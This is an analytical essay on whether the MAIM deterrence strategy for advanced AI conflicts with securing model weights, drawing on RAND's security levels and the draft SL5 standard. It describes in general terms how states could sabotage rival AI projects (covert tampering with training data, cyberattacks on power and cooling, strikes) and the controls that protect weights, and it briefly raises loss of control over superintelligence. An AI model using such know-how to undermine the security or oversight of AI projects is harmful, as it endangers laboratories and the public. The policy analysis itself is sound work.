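# Can an AI Deterrence Strategy Ask for Both Secure Model Weights and Projects That Rivals Can Sabotage?

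## Why guarding AI models and keeping them open to sabotage seem to conflict

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence between states that develop advanced AI. Under MAIM, a state holds back from bidding for dominance in AI because it expects rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. They also urge governments to guard the most capable models against theft, so that terrorists cannot get hold of them. These two recommendations seem to conflict because many of the security measures that prevent theft also prevent sabotage.

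### What there is to steal and what there is to break

A frontier AI project trains models that match or surpass the best existing ones. It needs many thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to power and cool them, and staff to write the code, choose the data and run the experiments. During a training run, which can last months, the chips adjust a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. These weights are most of what the project gets for its money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, including chips, data and engineering.

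A thief skips nearly all of that. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of calculations that the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. A thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated that running the model costs under half a cent per 750 words or so of text. The safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests offer little protection against a thief, because they are often in the weights too. *AI Security Priorities* points out that whoever has the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model at scale.

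No one can recall a stolen copy, either. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its online service, but it can't control a file on someone else's machine, and the thief can copy that file as often as he likes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaked weights as "irreversibly proliferated". RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. The clearer case was the leak of a Meta language model in 2023.

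Sabotage is any deliberate disabling or degrading of a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to a missile strike. The victim can usually rebuild, so a saboteur mostly delays the project by months or years and may have to attack again. By contrast, a single successful theft defeats a policy of keeping weights secret.

### Denial and punishment

To deter someone is to discourage them from an act by making them expect it to go badly for them. The essay *doubting deterrence by denial* describes deterrence by denial as discouraging an act by "making it infeasible or unlikely to succeed", as a bank vault does with theft. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens retaliation, as the law does with prison sentences. Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers works mostly by punishment, because a first strike would destroy its target but the retaliation would destroy the attacker.

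MAIM borrows its name from Mutual Assured Destruction but mostly works differently. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stresses that MAIM rests on preemption and needs no retaliation. Rivals disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, and the prospect of disruption can deter even if nobody could prove who was behind it. This is deterrence by denial, which works because the racing state expects to fail.

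A state that threatens denial has to be able to reach the rival's project, so each measure that makes the project harder to reach also makes the threat less believable. A threat of punishment, such as sanctions, doesn't depend on how secure the rival's laboratories are, because the punishment can target something else.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how demanding pure denial is. Let V be the value of a decisive lead in AI, C the cost of trying for it, p the chance that rivals' sabotage works, and P any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. Trying is worthwhile when (1 − p)V is greater than C + pP. If the lead is worth a hundred times the cost of trying and there is no further punishment, sabotage has to work 99 times in 100 before trying stops being worthwhile. A punishment worth half as much as the lead lowers that figure to 66 in 100. No government could really fill in these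 numbers, but sabotage clearly has to be more reliable when a failed attempt costs less.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point to the same weakness. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races anyway must spend heavily on protecting itself, which slows it down, confirms its hostile intentions and invites a harsher response. This reply has some force, but it relies on punishment again. It also treats hardening, meaning any effort to make a project resistant to espionage, cyberattack or physical attack, as a sign of aggression, even though laboratories need some hardening to keep terrorists out.

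### The two recommendations

The case for MAIM starts from a dilemma about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises it, a state that builds superintelligence either controls it and can threaten its rivals, or loses control of it and endangers everybody. Rivals have reason to interfere in both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. To make interference predictable, they want states to understand how hostile steps would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and not rush to harden projects against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say this arrangement keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable".

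In December 2025, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separated two claims that this argument runs together. The first is a forecast that rivals will sabotage a unilateral bid for superintelligence, or credibly threaten to, and that this will hold it back. He gives about a 25% chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. The second is a recommendation that states make this kind of deterrence more likely and more stable. Only the recommendation seems to conflict with guarding models. Someone who merely predicts that China will be able to sabotage American laboratories can consistently urge them to tighten security, and the prediction might even be the reason for urging it.

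Nonproliferation, the second recommendation, is aimed at those whom a threat of sabotage would not deter. Hendrycks and colleagues call them rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A terrorist cell, for example, has no data centre to threaten. On their account, deterrence constrains an adversary's intentions, while nonproliferation limits its capabilities. They propose that governments track advanced chips, that developers build in safeguards against misuse, and that both protect model weights as states protect classified intelligence. Weight security, meaning measures that prevent the weights from being stolen or leaked, is the part that conflicts with MAIM.

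### RAND's five security levels

Calling model weights "secure" means little without saying which attackers they are secure against. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. Each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the class of attack a system should withstand.

| Level | What the system should withstand | RAND's examples |
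|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing low priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
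| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; the top states, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The last two rows both include the most capable states but differ in how hard those states try. A phrase such as "secure against China" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify how much effort China would make. A government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance would presumably make that rival's laboratory one of its top targets, and SL4 does not cover that kind of operation. RAND is also less confident about SL5. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system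 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that laboratories would need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require. It describes the attacker as about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Current security is far below that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 that places both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but Anthropic's own risk report from August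 put sophisticated state attackers outside the scope of its current safeguards.

RAND's experts agreed fairly well about the lower security levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. The scale alone can't settle which group is right. If the first group is, laboratories could shut superpowers out with measures they are already close to completing. If the second group is, a superpower can always get in, and better security doesn't weaken MAIM.

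### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that it works when its owner needs it. A spy who copies the weights or reads progress reports breaches confidentiality but may leave everything else running normally. Corrupting the training data attacks integrity, and cutting the power attacks availability.

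RAND's scale covers the confidentiality of the weights. The report addresses theft, copying and mimicry, and explicitly leaves integrity and availability for other work. A laboratory could therefore meet RAND's SL5 and still lose a training run to a power cut. One SL5 measure even deliberately reduces availability by barring staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

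Thiergart and colleagues use "SL5" more broadly. They name all three properties as objectives, and their building requirements depend on whether a laboratory worries only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage. Anyone who writes "SL5" into a deterrence strategy has to say which version they mean, because the broader one includes resistance to the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

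### Two sentences and three charges

The strategy seems to contradict itself because it calls for laboratories that are hard to penetrate and for rivals to be confident that they can penetrate them.

The sentences conflict sharply because they apply to the same laboratories at the same time. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is protecting a laboratory that is approaching fully automated AI research, and they note that rival states will want either to acquire such capabilities or to stop others from having them. That laboratory is on the threshold of an intelligence recursion, so it has the strongest claim to protection and also most needs to stay open to sabotage under MAIM.

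Critics who say that the recommendations conflict could mean three things, and each calls for different evidence. The simplest is that the recommendations contradict each other, so no laboratory could satisfy both. This is true only if "penetrate" means the same act by the same party in both recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that it does, since they aim weight security at rogue actors and MAIM at rival powers. One workable counterexample would defeat the charge, such as a laboratory whose weights nobody can copy but whose power supply a rival's missiles can reach. If no such case existed, a drafter would have to give up one of the recommendations.

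A subtler complaint is that the strategy depends, without saying so, on its own security advice being ignored. The complaint has some basis. When Hendrycks and Khoja explain why states can sabotage frontier projects, one of their reasons is that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to well-resourced nations. Delaney, too, expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical progress inside US projects. But part of the case for MAIM would survive even if every laboratory followed the security advice in full. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and to chip supply chains that powerful states could block for months or years, and better protection of the weights changes neither. Better security would weaken rivals' ability to watch a project from inside much more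 than their ability to wreck it. A drafter who relies on weak security should say so and explain what happens when it improves.

The remaining possibility is that the recommendations are compatible up to some level of security and conflict above it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that security in the main projects has to be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of non-state actors, yet weak enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's work. They list whether security will in fact be at that level as an open research question. Delaney suggests that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue level 5, since rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it by cyberattack have less reason to resort to missiles. On this view, a strategy needs a maximum level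 of security as well as a minimum, and somebody has to tell laboratories to stop improving security when they reach the maximum. The minimum may also be higher than Barnett and Scher's wording suggests. They mention only non-state actors, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states among the rogues, and even a small state can use an intelligence service to try to steal AI.

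## Establish what each strategy asks for, and against whom

Strategy documents seldom use "secure" and "sabotage" precisely enough for a reader to tell whether the two aims clash. A reader can quickly find out by identifying what should be secured and against whom, and what should be open to sabotage and by whom.

The drafter of a strategy may want to protect model weights, research ideas, a training run or the data centre itself from a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The target of sabotage may be one activity, such as an intelligence recursion, or a country's whole AI industry. The saboteur may be a single rival, several states, or the drafter's own government.

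Once the blanks are filled in, it makes sense to compare the two parties first. If a strategy keeps terrorists out and lets China in, its recommendations are consistent in principle, and the remaining question is whether any real security measure can stop terrorists without also stopping China. If China is the party in both blanks, consistency depends on what China is supposed to be kept from and what it is supposed to reach. A laboratory can protect its weights from China and still leave its power supply exposed, but it can't make a data centre proof against Chinese attack while its government relies on China being able to disable it.

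If a blank can't be filled from the paper, it should stay empty, because a generous reader will otherwise fill it with whatever makes the strategy work. The blanks also don't separate forecasts from recommendations, because "China can get into American laboratories" and "China should be able to get into American laboratories" produce the same entries.

### Filling in the blanks for *Superintelligence Strategy*

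Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with the first two blanks in their section on information security, where they call for securing the weights of the most capable models. They consider security that could stop a superpower implausible, so they aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They warn that going further would raise the risk of escalation, and they set the same limit in a table that compares low, medium and high degrees of control. They take a similar line on physical protection, favouring understandings between states not to fortify data centres.

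The strategy therefore deliberately excludes rival superpowers from the actors its security advice is meant to stop, so its two requests do not flatly contradict each other. This also weakens the charge that the strategy quietly relies on laboratories ignoring that advice, since the advice does not ask them to keep out superpowers. A critic can still call the advice bad or doubt that anyone could follow it.

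Hendrycks was blunter in *On the rationality of deterring ASI* (2025), a LessWrong post introducing the paper. He wrote that SL5 has benefits but is "a remarkably daunting task", and arguably much less crucial than security against non-state actors and insiders, which he equated with "SL3 or SL4". Those levels differ greatly, because SL3 already covers well-resourced terrorists and insiders, while SL4 would also block much of the routine spying that is supposed to keep a rival superpower informed. Anyone adopting this limit therefore needs to choose between SL3 and SL4.

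The paper's main example of what rivals would sabotage is an intelligence recursion. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he doesn't expect an AI with expert knowledge of virology to provoke sabotage between superpowers. Biological weapons appeal mostly to those who can't afford better ones, so superpowers share an interest in keeping such an AI away from rogue actors. He thinks superpowers would sabotage AI that threatened their nuclear deterrents, for example by making the oceans transparent enough to find submarines or by designing an effective missile defence.

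This gives a second way to separate the recommendations: weight security would be for capabilities that terrorists could use, and sabotage for capabilities that would let one state dominate the others. The distinction helps explain why each recommendation exists, but it is less helpful to someone writing rules for a laboratory. A general model that is good enough at research to start an intelligence recursion will probably be good at virology too, so the same weights, in the same building, would hold both kinds of capability.

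The potential saboteurs include the United States and Russia as well as China. In the interview, Hendrycks also wanted the United States to get better at spying on AI programmes abroad and to develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants around them, so that nobody would need to resort to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss Russia, and suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete. If the regime has to reassure several states, a laboratory can't be so secure that the state least able to break in is shut out. Hendrycks, Khoja and Delaney don't say which state that is.

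### Why stop short of superpower-proof security?

In the interview, Hendrycks said that a rival who got into the laboratories' workplace messaging could follow nearly everything they do. When Frazier began to say he hoped somebody had told the messaging company to tighten its security, Hendrycks interrupted to say he was not claiming that the company should try to make itself secure against states.

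His reasons were that American laboratories would have to dismiss their Chinese staff or put everybody through security clearance, and perhaps move the remaining staff to an isolated site. He thought the work would take many years, make the companies less competitive, and be destabilizing. In his LessWrong post, he makes much the same arguments against a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. He says that rivals would easily find the data centres, many researchers would fail to get a clearance, and the United States would lose too much of its lead by protecting secrets from a determined superpower.

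Nearly all of these reasons are about cost, and only one is about stability. Better tools or public money might make SL5 affordable, and a drafter who accepts the limit only because of cost should then support SL5, while one who accepts it for the sake of stability should oppose SL5 whatever it costs. Hendrycks seems to hold both views, so his advice would still hold if costs fell, but it would then rest only on the stability argument, which he spends far less time on.

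He does offer a precedent in support of stability, the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. He is right that rivals have sometimes agreed to keep fewer secrets in order to feel safer. But the governments in that treaty knew when the flights were coming and had agreed on what the aircraft could carry. If a laboratory has poor security, a rival can see whatever it happens to find, including the weights, and so can any other competent intruder. The treaty is a better precedent for inspections than for leaving security weak.

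Hendrycks wants inspections too. His post recommends tamper-evident cameras in data centres, physical visits, and eventually AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. If measures like these worked, rivals would have much less need to break in, which would remove part of the reason for limiting security. They don't work yet, so for now MAIM has to rely on spies.

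### Does the detailed advice stay within the limit?

The paper distinguishes terrorists from superpowers in its aim. Its practical advice to laboratories includes vetting staff, receiving threat intelligence from the government, and following the principle of least privilege. Each of these measures should be checked against that distinction, because a security measure counters a method of attack, usually regardless of who uses it.

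Vetting suits the aim if the vetters look for people likely to leak a model on principle. Hendrycks's reluctance to put whole workforces through clearance suggests that he has this lighter kind in mind. But he also told Frazier that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American laboratories, and that China could put pressure on them through relatives at home, though he added that he was not calling them spies. Such pressure is one of the first things an ordinary vetting officer asks about. To stay within the paper's limit, the vetters would have to look for ideological leakers and ignore foreign leverage, and it is hard to imagine a security agency agreeing to that.

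Threat intelligence, in which government agencies tell laboratories what they know about the people trying to break in, fits the limit less well. Those agencies presumably know a good deal about the hackers of rival states, and a laboratory that learns of a Chinese intrusion will stop it. The government could respect the limit only by passing on warnings about terrorists and withholding the rest. It might do that for a while to protect its sources, but a standing policy of doing so would be very difficult to defend once it became public.

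Least privilege means giving each employee and program only the access their job requires. This reduces the number of accounts through which anyone could copy the weights. A superpower can usually still get into one of the remaining accounts, while an opportunist may not be able to, so in practice the measure favours the stronger attacker, as the strategy requires. It may also make tampering with a training run harder.

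The limit appears in the paper's statement of aims but mostly not in its measures. A laboratory that followed all of this advice would become harder for everyone to enter, including superpowers. It would still be far from SL5, so the advice doesn't contradict the aim. But the measures set no stopping point, so somebody would have to add up their effects and decide when the laboratory had done enough.

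One reader of Hendrycks's post doubted that states would "stably sit at a level of security" that stops terrorists but admits peers, because ordinary security work would spill over into full fortification. The reader argued that the software in a training centre is compact enough to rewrite, that AI that is good at mathematics and coding makes it cheaper to prove the new software free of flaws, and that companies regularly replace their hardware anyway. The reader also thought that keeping weights from spreading already requires ironclad security, which would make it hard to treat a fortified computer as a threat. Hendrycks would reject this last step, since he thinks that stopping terrorists takes much less than ironclad security. The rest of the argument looks sound to the extent that cost is what limits security. A laboratory that could have much better security at little expense would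 need a positive reason to refuse it, and avoiding alarm among rival states is a reason for governments more than for companies.

### How Hendrycks and Khoja defend leaving projects unhardened

The September 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Khoja is the later and more developed statement of the MAIM position. When Khoja shared it, he wrote that it perhaps argues for the importance of AI deterrence better than the original paper does. Many readers may therefore start with the essay, but its scope is narrower than the original paper's.

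On hardening, the essay is more moderate than MAIM's reputation suggests. It recommends not hardening AI development against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". This would presumably allow better locks and passwords but rule out a data centre under a mountain. The words "could be seen" make a rival's perception the test, so American policymakers can't determine on their own whether a given measure is permissible. A rival might see the same wall as a precaution against burglars one year and as preparation for a race in another. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss red lines with one another, and their position on hardening implies that those talks would have to cover security measures as well as AI research.

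They give several reasons for leaving projects exposed, besides the claim that hardening slows a racing state and reveals its intentions. The most important, they say, is again that defending against every route of attack would, in the near term, take a great deal of time and effort and badly hurt competitiveness. They also argue that a state is more likely to strike early or by mistake if it can't see a rival's project well and knows that a breakthrough could come suddenly. The remark about Russia is relevant here, because a state that has lost its milder options may turn to worse ones. They conclude that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic.

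The argument from fear is the better of the two, because it doesn't depend on what security costs this year. But it assumes that a rival who can see into a project will usually be reassured by what it sees. A spy inside a laboratory that is about to automate its research would have alarming news to report. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that this is when a state ought to be alarmed, and that a rival who learns early can begin with small steps. That is plausible if an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, as they say most projections suggest, but much less plausible if it takes days or weeks. David Abecassis, one of their critics, takes that faster possibility seriously. They reply that transparency would then let states set earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

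Hendrycks and Khoja don't mean this exposure to last for ever. They hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. Inspections and other agreed checks would first supplement espionage and sabotage. This makes "do not harden" a temporary policy, so a strategy that adopts it should state what would end it, such as a working inspection system, and what laboratories may do to their security at that point. Hendrycks and Khoja leave this open.

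The essay doesn't mention terrorists. It notes how lax most laboratories are but doesn't ask them to improve. Of the four blanks, it fills the two about sabotage and leaves the two about security empty. Someone who read only this essay wouldn't learn that its lead author also wants to guard weights against theft. Anyone who wants both recommendations has to take the lower limit on security from the March paper and the argument against hardening from the September essay.

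### Forecast or recommendation?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper described how the world will work or how it should. They examined only the first claim. A commenter on their essay, who refers to what "we discuss" in the paper, conceded that it could have been clearer and then separated the two claims.

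According to the comment, the descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple any rival project that needs vast, centralised computing power, and have an incentive to do so when they fear falling far behind or think the rival may lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should work to preserve this mutual vulnerability as circumstances change. The commenter expects AI development to need less centralised computing, infrastructure to be hardened, and projects to become so secure that rivals find it harder to watch them or steal their weights. States that like the stability of mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralised anyway, disclose how much they have and what it is doing, and leave some of it unprotected. A state could impose some of this alone, for example by threatening to sabotage anyone who starts building a large underground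 data centre, but the rest would need consent on both sides.

Good weight security appears in that list as a problem for the regime to manage. The commenter also suggests that stealing weights is arguably a way of maiming a rival, because it narrows the gap between the two states. This would change the meaning of the blanks. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats theft as a danger from terrorists and insiders. In the commenter's view, theft by a superpower is a tool of deterrence, and protecting the weights from that superpower would remove it. Wildeford and Delaney had made a related point, that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry couldn't keep up.

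Tolerating such thefts creates a problem that neither the comment nor the essay addresses. Once China has a copy, terrorists have a second place to steal it from, and the United States does not control how well China guards it. The nonproliferation half of the strategy would then depend as much on Chinese security as on American security. China has its own reasons to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so it may guard the copy well. But anyone drafting a strategy that treats theft by superpowers as harmless, or even useful, should at least say who is responsible for guarding the second copy.

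The comment is one person's interpretation, posted under a blog post, and shouldn't be treated as the paper's agreed position. But its central distinction is sound and matches the one Delaney later drew. Delaney's forecast depends on three premises. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives his overall figure of about 25%. A reader of the review preferred higher figures, which come to about 60% for milder forms of sabotage, but noted that the premises are highly correlated, which makes simple multiplication unreliable. The same reader expected the arrangement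 to last only a few years before training became cheap enough to hide or hardening became too effective.

If the reader is right about that, the forecast will stop being true unless states act on the recommendation. The recommendation needs its own argument, because projects being vulnerable doesn't show that they should be. Delaney compares a war over AI that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Which of these to risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence with and without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. People who agree on the facts about laboratory security could therefore still disagree about whether to improve it.

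In practice, the paper's supporters treat it as advice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promoted it with a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". MIRI, which also published Barnett and Scher's agenda, describes MAIM as a proposed regime in its critique, *Refining MAIM*. A LessWrong reader who otherwise praised the paper was unhappy that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as bound to happen.

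When a sentence could be either a forecast or a recommendation, a drafter can ask how its author would react if laboratories became much more secure next year. It is a recommendation if the author would object to the new security, rather than just revise the forecast. By this test, *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a recommendation when it warns that stronger security would raise the risk of escalation. The remark by Hendrycks and Khoja about lax laboratories is, taken alone, only an observation.

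### Other strategies in the same four blanks

The SL5 Task Force takes nearly the opposite position to Hendrycks and Khoja's essay. Thiergart directs it and Tzfati is on its technical staff, and its planned products include a draft standard and a plan for reaching SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security that can withstand the most capable states. The task force wants to protect more than the secrecy of the weights because it fears that adversaries might manipulate advanced AI systems or take them over. Its programme makes no allowance for sabotage by anyone. A government that adopted both this programme and MAIM would be securing its projects against the same superpowers that must be able to sabotage them under MAIM, so it would have to choose between the two.

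It might be able to postpone the choice. The task force aims to give American laboratories the option of SL5, which they could switch on within three to six months of deciding to. Preparing the measures without using them would be formally compatible with MAIM, because laboratories would remain vulnerable to sabotage for now. Rivals would also have a new worry, because the vulnerability could end within six months. The institute thinks that, on the present path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI research is automated, so a decision to switch it on might well fall in the period that worries rivals most.

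Wildeford and Delaney sketch an option for a United States that refuses to accept MAIM. It would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects, and make it difficult for an enemy to judge how advanced they were or where to strike. They call this option risky and don't endorse it, but say it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It is at least consistent, because it treats the rival state as an attacker to keep out and gives no one permission to sabotage anything. Their support for nonproliferation also fits easily with it, because security meant to stop China will stop most terrorists too.

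Delaney's later review lists policies for each side. People who prefer MAIM should build data centres in remote places, forgo security level 5, make China more aware of the dangers of a race, and prepare military plans that give leaders better options in a crisis. People who prefer an American race should harden data centres early, spread training across many sites, threaten severe retaliation, and look for commitments that would persuade China that the United States does not mean to crush it. The first list sets a maximum level of security but no minimum. Delaney never says how secure a laboratory must be against terrorists, so someone could follow the list fully with no weight security at all, though he surely doesn't intend that.

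"Rogue" has a different meaning in an older proposal. As MIRI recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His rogue is any country outside the agreement that violates it, which could be a superpower. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't count superpowers as rogues, and leave the deterring to them. A drafter who took "rogue" from both sources without defining it could end up using it for both the target of the sabotage and the thief to keep out.

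Among the documents in the table, only *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both weight security and exposure to sabotage and says whom each is for. Barnett and Scher also mention both, but as a condition that a regime of mutual sabotage would have to meet.

| Strategy | Secure what, against whom | Sabotage of what, by whom | Which recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Model weights, against terrorists and insiders but not superpowers | Bids for AI dominance, by rival states | Both |
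| Hendrycks and Khoja | Left blank, apart from a warning against drastic hardening | Projects racing to superintelligence, by rival states | Exposure to sabotage only |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Frontier AI development, against the most capable states | Left blank | Security only |
| Wildeford and Delaney, option of refusing MAIM | AI projects and knowledge of their progress, against rival states | None accepted; threat of massive retaliation | Security only |
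| Delaney, list for those who prefer MAIM | A ceiling below level 5; no floor and no named thief | Data centres and AI projects, by rival states | Exposure to sabotage only |
| Delaney, list for those who prefer a US race | Data centres and training, against China | None accepted; threat of severe retaliation | Security only |

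## Match security measures to the sabotage they would stop

A laboratory's security consists of dozens of separate measures, each of which counters some attacks but not others. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack, such as running unauthorised code, does not make up for a gap in another, such as physical break-ins. Similarly, a laboratory can protect its weights well against theft and still be easy to shut down. A drafter therefore has to compare particular measures with particular acts of sabotage to find out how much of MAIM would still work if weights were well secured.

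### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the hostile acts open to a worried rival on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies secretly learn what a project is doing, so that their government can judge whether to worry and what it could attack. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the work without revealing that anyone has interfered, for example by tampering with training data. The third is an overt cyberattack, which does visible damage, typically to a data centre's power or cooling. The fourth is a kinetic strike, a physical attack on the data centre or its power supply. The highest rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI.

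The higher rungs are more visible and more likely to start a war. They are also harder for a laboratory to defend against, since a company can change its passwords but can't run an air defence system.

Some kinds of interference have no obvious place on the ladder. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an essay on AI as an instrument of national power, predicts that states will exploit weaknesses in supply chains and stir up local resentment of data centres and of the electricity and water projects that serve them. A campaign that held up a power line for two years could delay an AI project more than most hacking would, and no security measure inside the laboratory would affect the campaign.

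### Theft as a form of sabotage

The paper counts theft of weights as covert sabotage. Theft leaves the original model running but narrows its owner's lead. Most sabotage supports deterrence by denial by making the bid more likely to fail, but theft does so by making success less valuable.

Weight security therefore forbids outright one of the acts that the deterrent uses, even if its stated purpose is only to stop terrorists.

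Theft is a poor deterrent, though. A rival needs enough chips to use what it has stolen, and automated research would take far more of them than running a few copies of a model. If the victim's AI systems are building better successors every month, the stolen copy also goes out of date, and the thief has to keep stealing or start an intelligence recursion of its own. Starting a second recursion is a particular problem for MAIM, which is supposed to prevent a state from losing control of superintelligence as well as from dominating others with it. It may prevent dominance, but it adds a second project that could lose control.

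A drafter could therefore remove theft from the ladder and lose little. The main drawback would be that a rival government that had been counting on theft to keep up, as Wildeford and Delaney think China could, might feel less safe. That is a reason to tell rivals about the change early, but only a weak reason to leave the weights exposed.

It is harder to say whether the measures that stop theft also stop the rest of the ladder.

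### Six families of protection

RAND's report and the draft SL5 standard are the most detailed public accounts of what strong weight security involves. RAND lists measures for each of its five levels. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in ten families, adapted from the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They chose controls that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, because laboratories would have to start preparing them now. For comparison with the ladder, the measures in both documents fall into six groups: isolated networks, limits on outgoing data, restricted access, vetted staff, trusted hardware and protected facilities.

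The SL5 draft isolates all training, research and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Researchers can't write and run code freely in an enclave; it has to be tested and signed first. AI-written experiments run elsewhere on the network in confined environments.

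A limit on outgoing data physically caps how fast anything can leave an enclave. It works because weights are enormous and most legitimate outputs are small. If a model takes up two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobits per second, copying the whole model out would take about five years, even if nobody noticed. A ten-page progress report in plain text would take under three seconds. These figures are illustrative, as the draft leaves the actual cap open. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. It also fails if models become small relative to what they produce, or if someone can carry a disk out of the building.

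Restricted access and vetting are meant to guard against insiders. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants authorised users to reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Some of its experts thought no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others thought so low a number unnecessary or unworkable. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. It also sorts staff into five tiers and allows only the top tier into the most protected areas without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a superpower, because companies lack the government's powers to investigate.

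Trusted hardware is meant to keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the computer around the AI chip. The chip decrypts the weights only inside itself, encrypts what it sends to other chips, and runs only software with a valid signature. Current commercial chips don't yet do all of this, and manufacturers have to build the missing features into their designs years in advance. Under the draft, laboratories would also inspect hardware for counterfeits and tampering.

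Protected facilities have guards, alarms, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out. RAND's 38 ways of stealing weights include an armed break-in and even a military takeover, but stopping soldiers who come to take the weights is a different problem from stopping a missile strike that would destroy the building.

### The measures against the ladder

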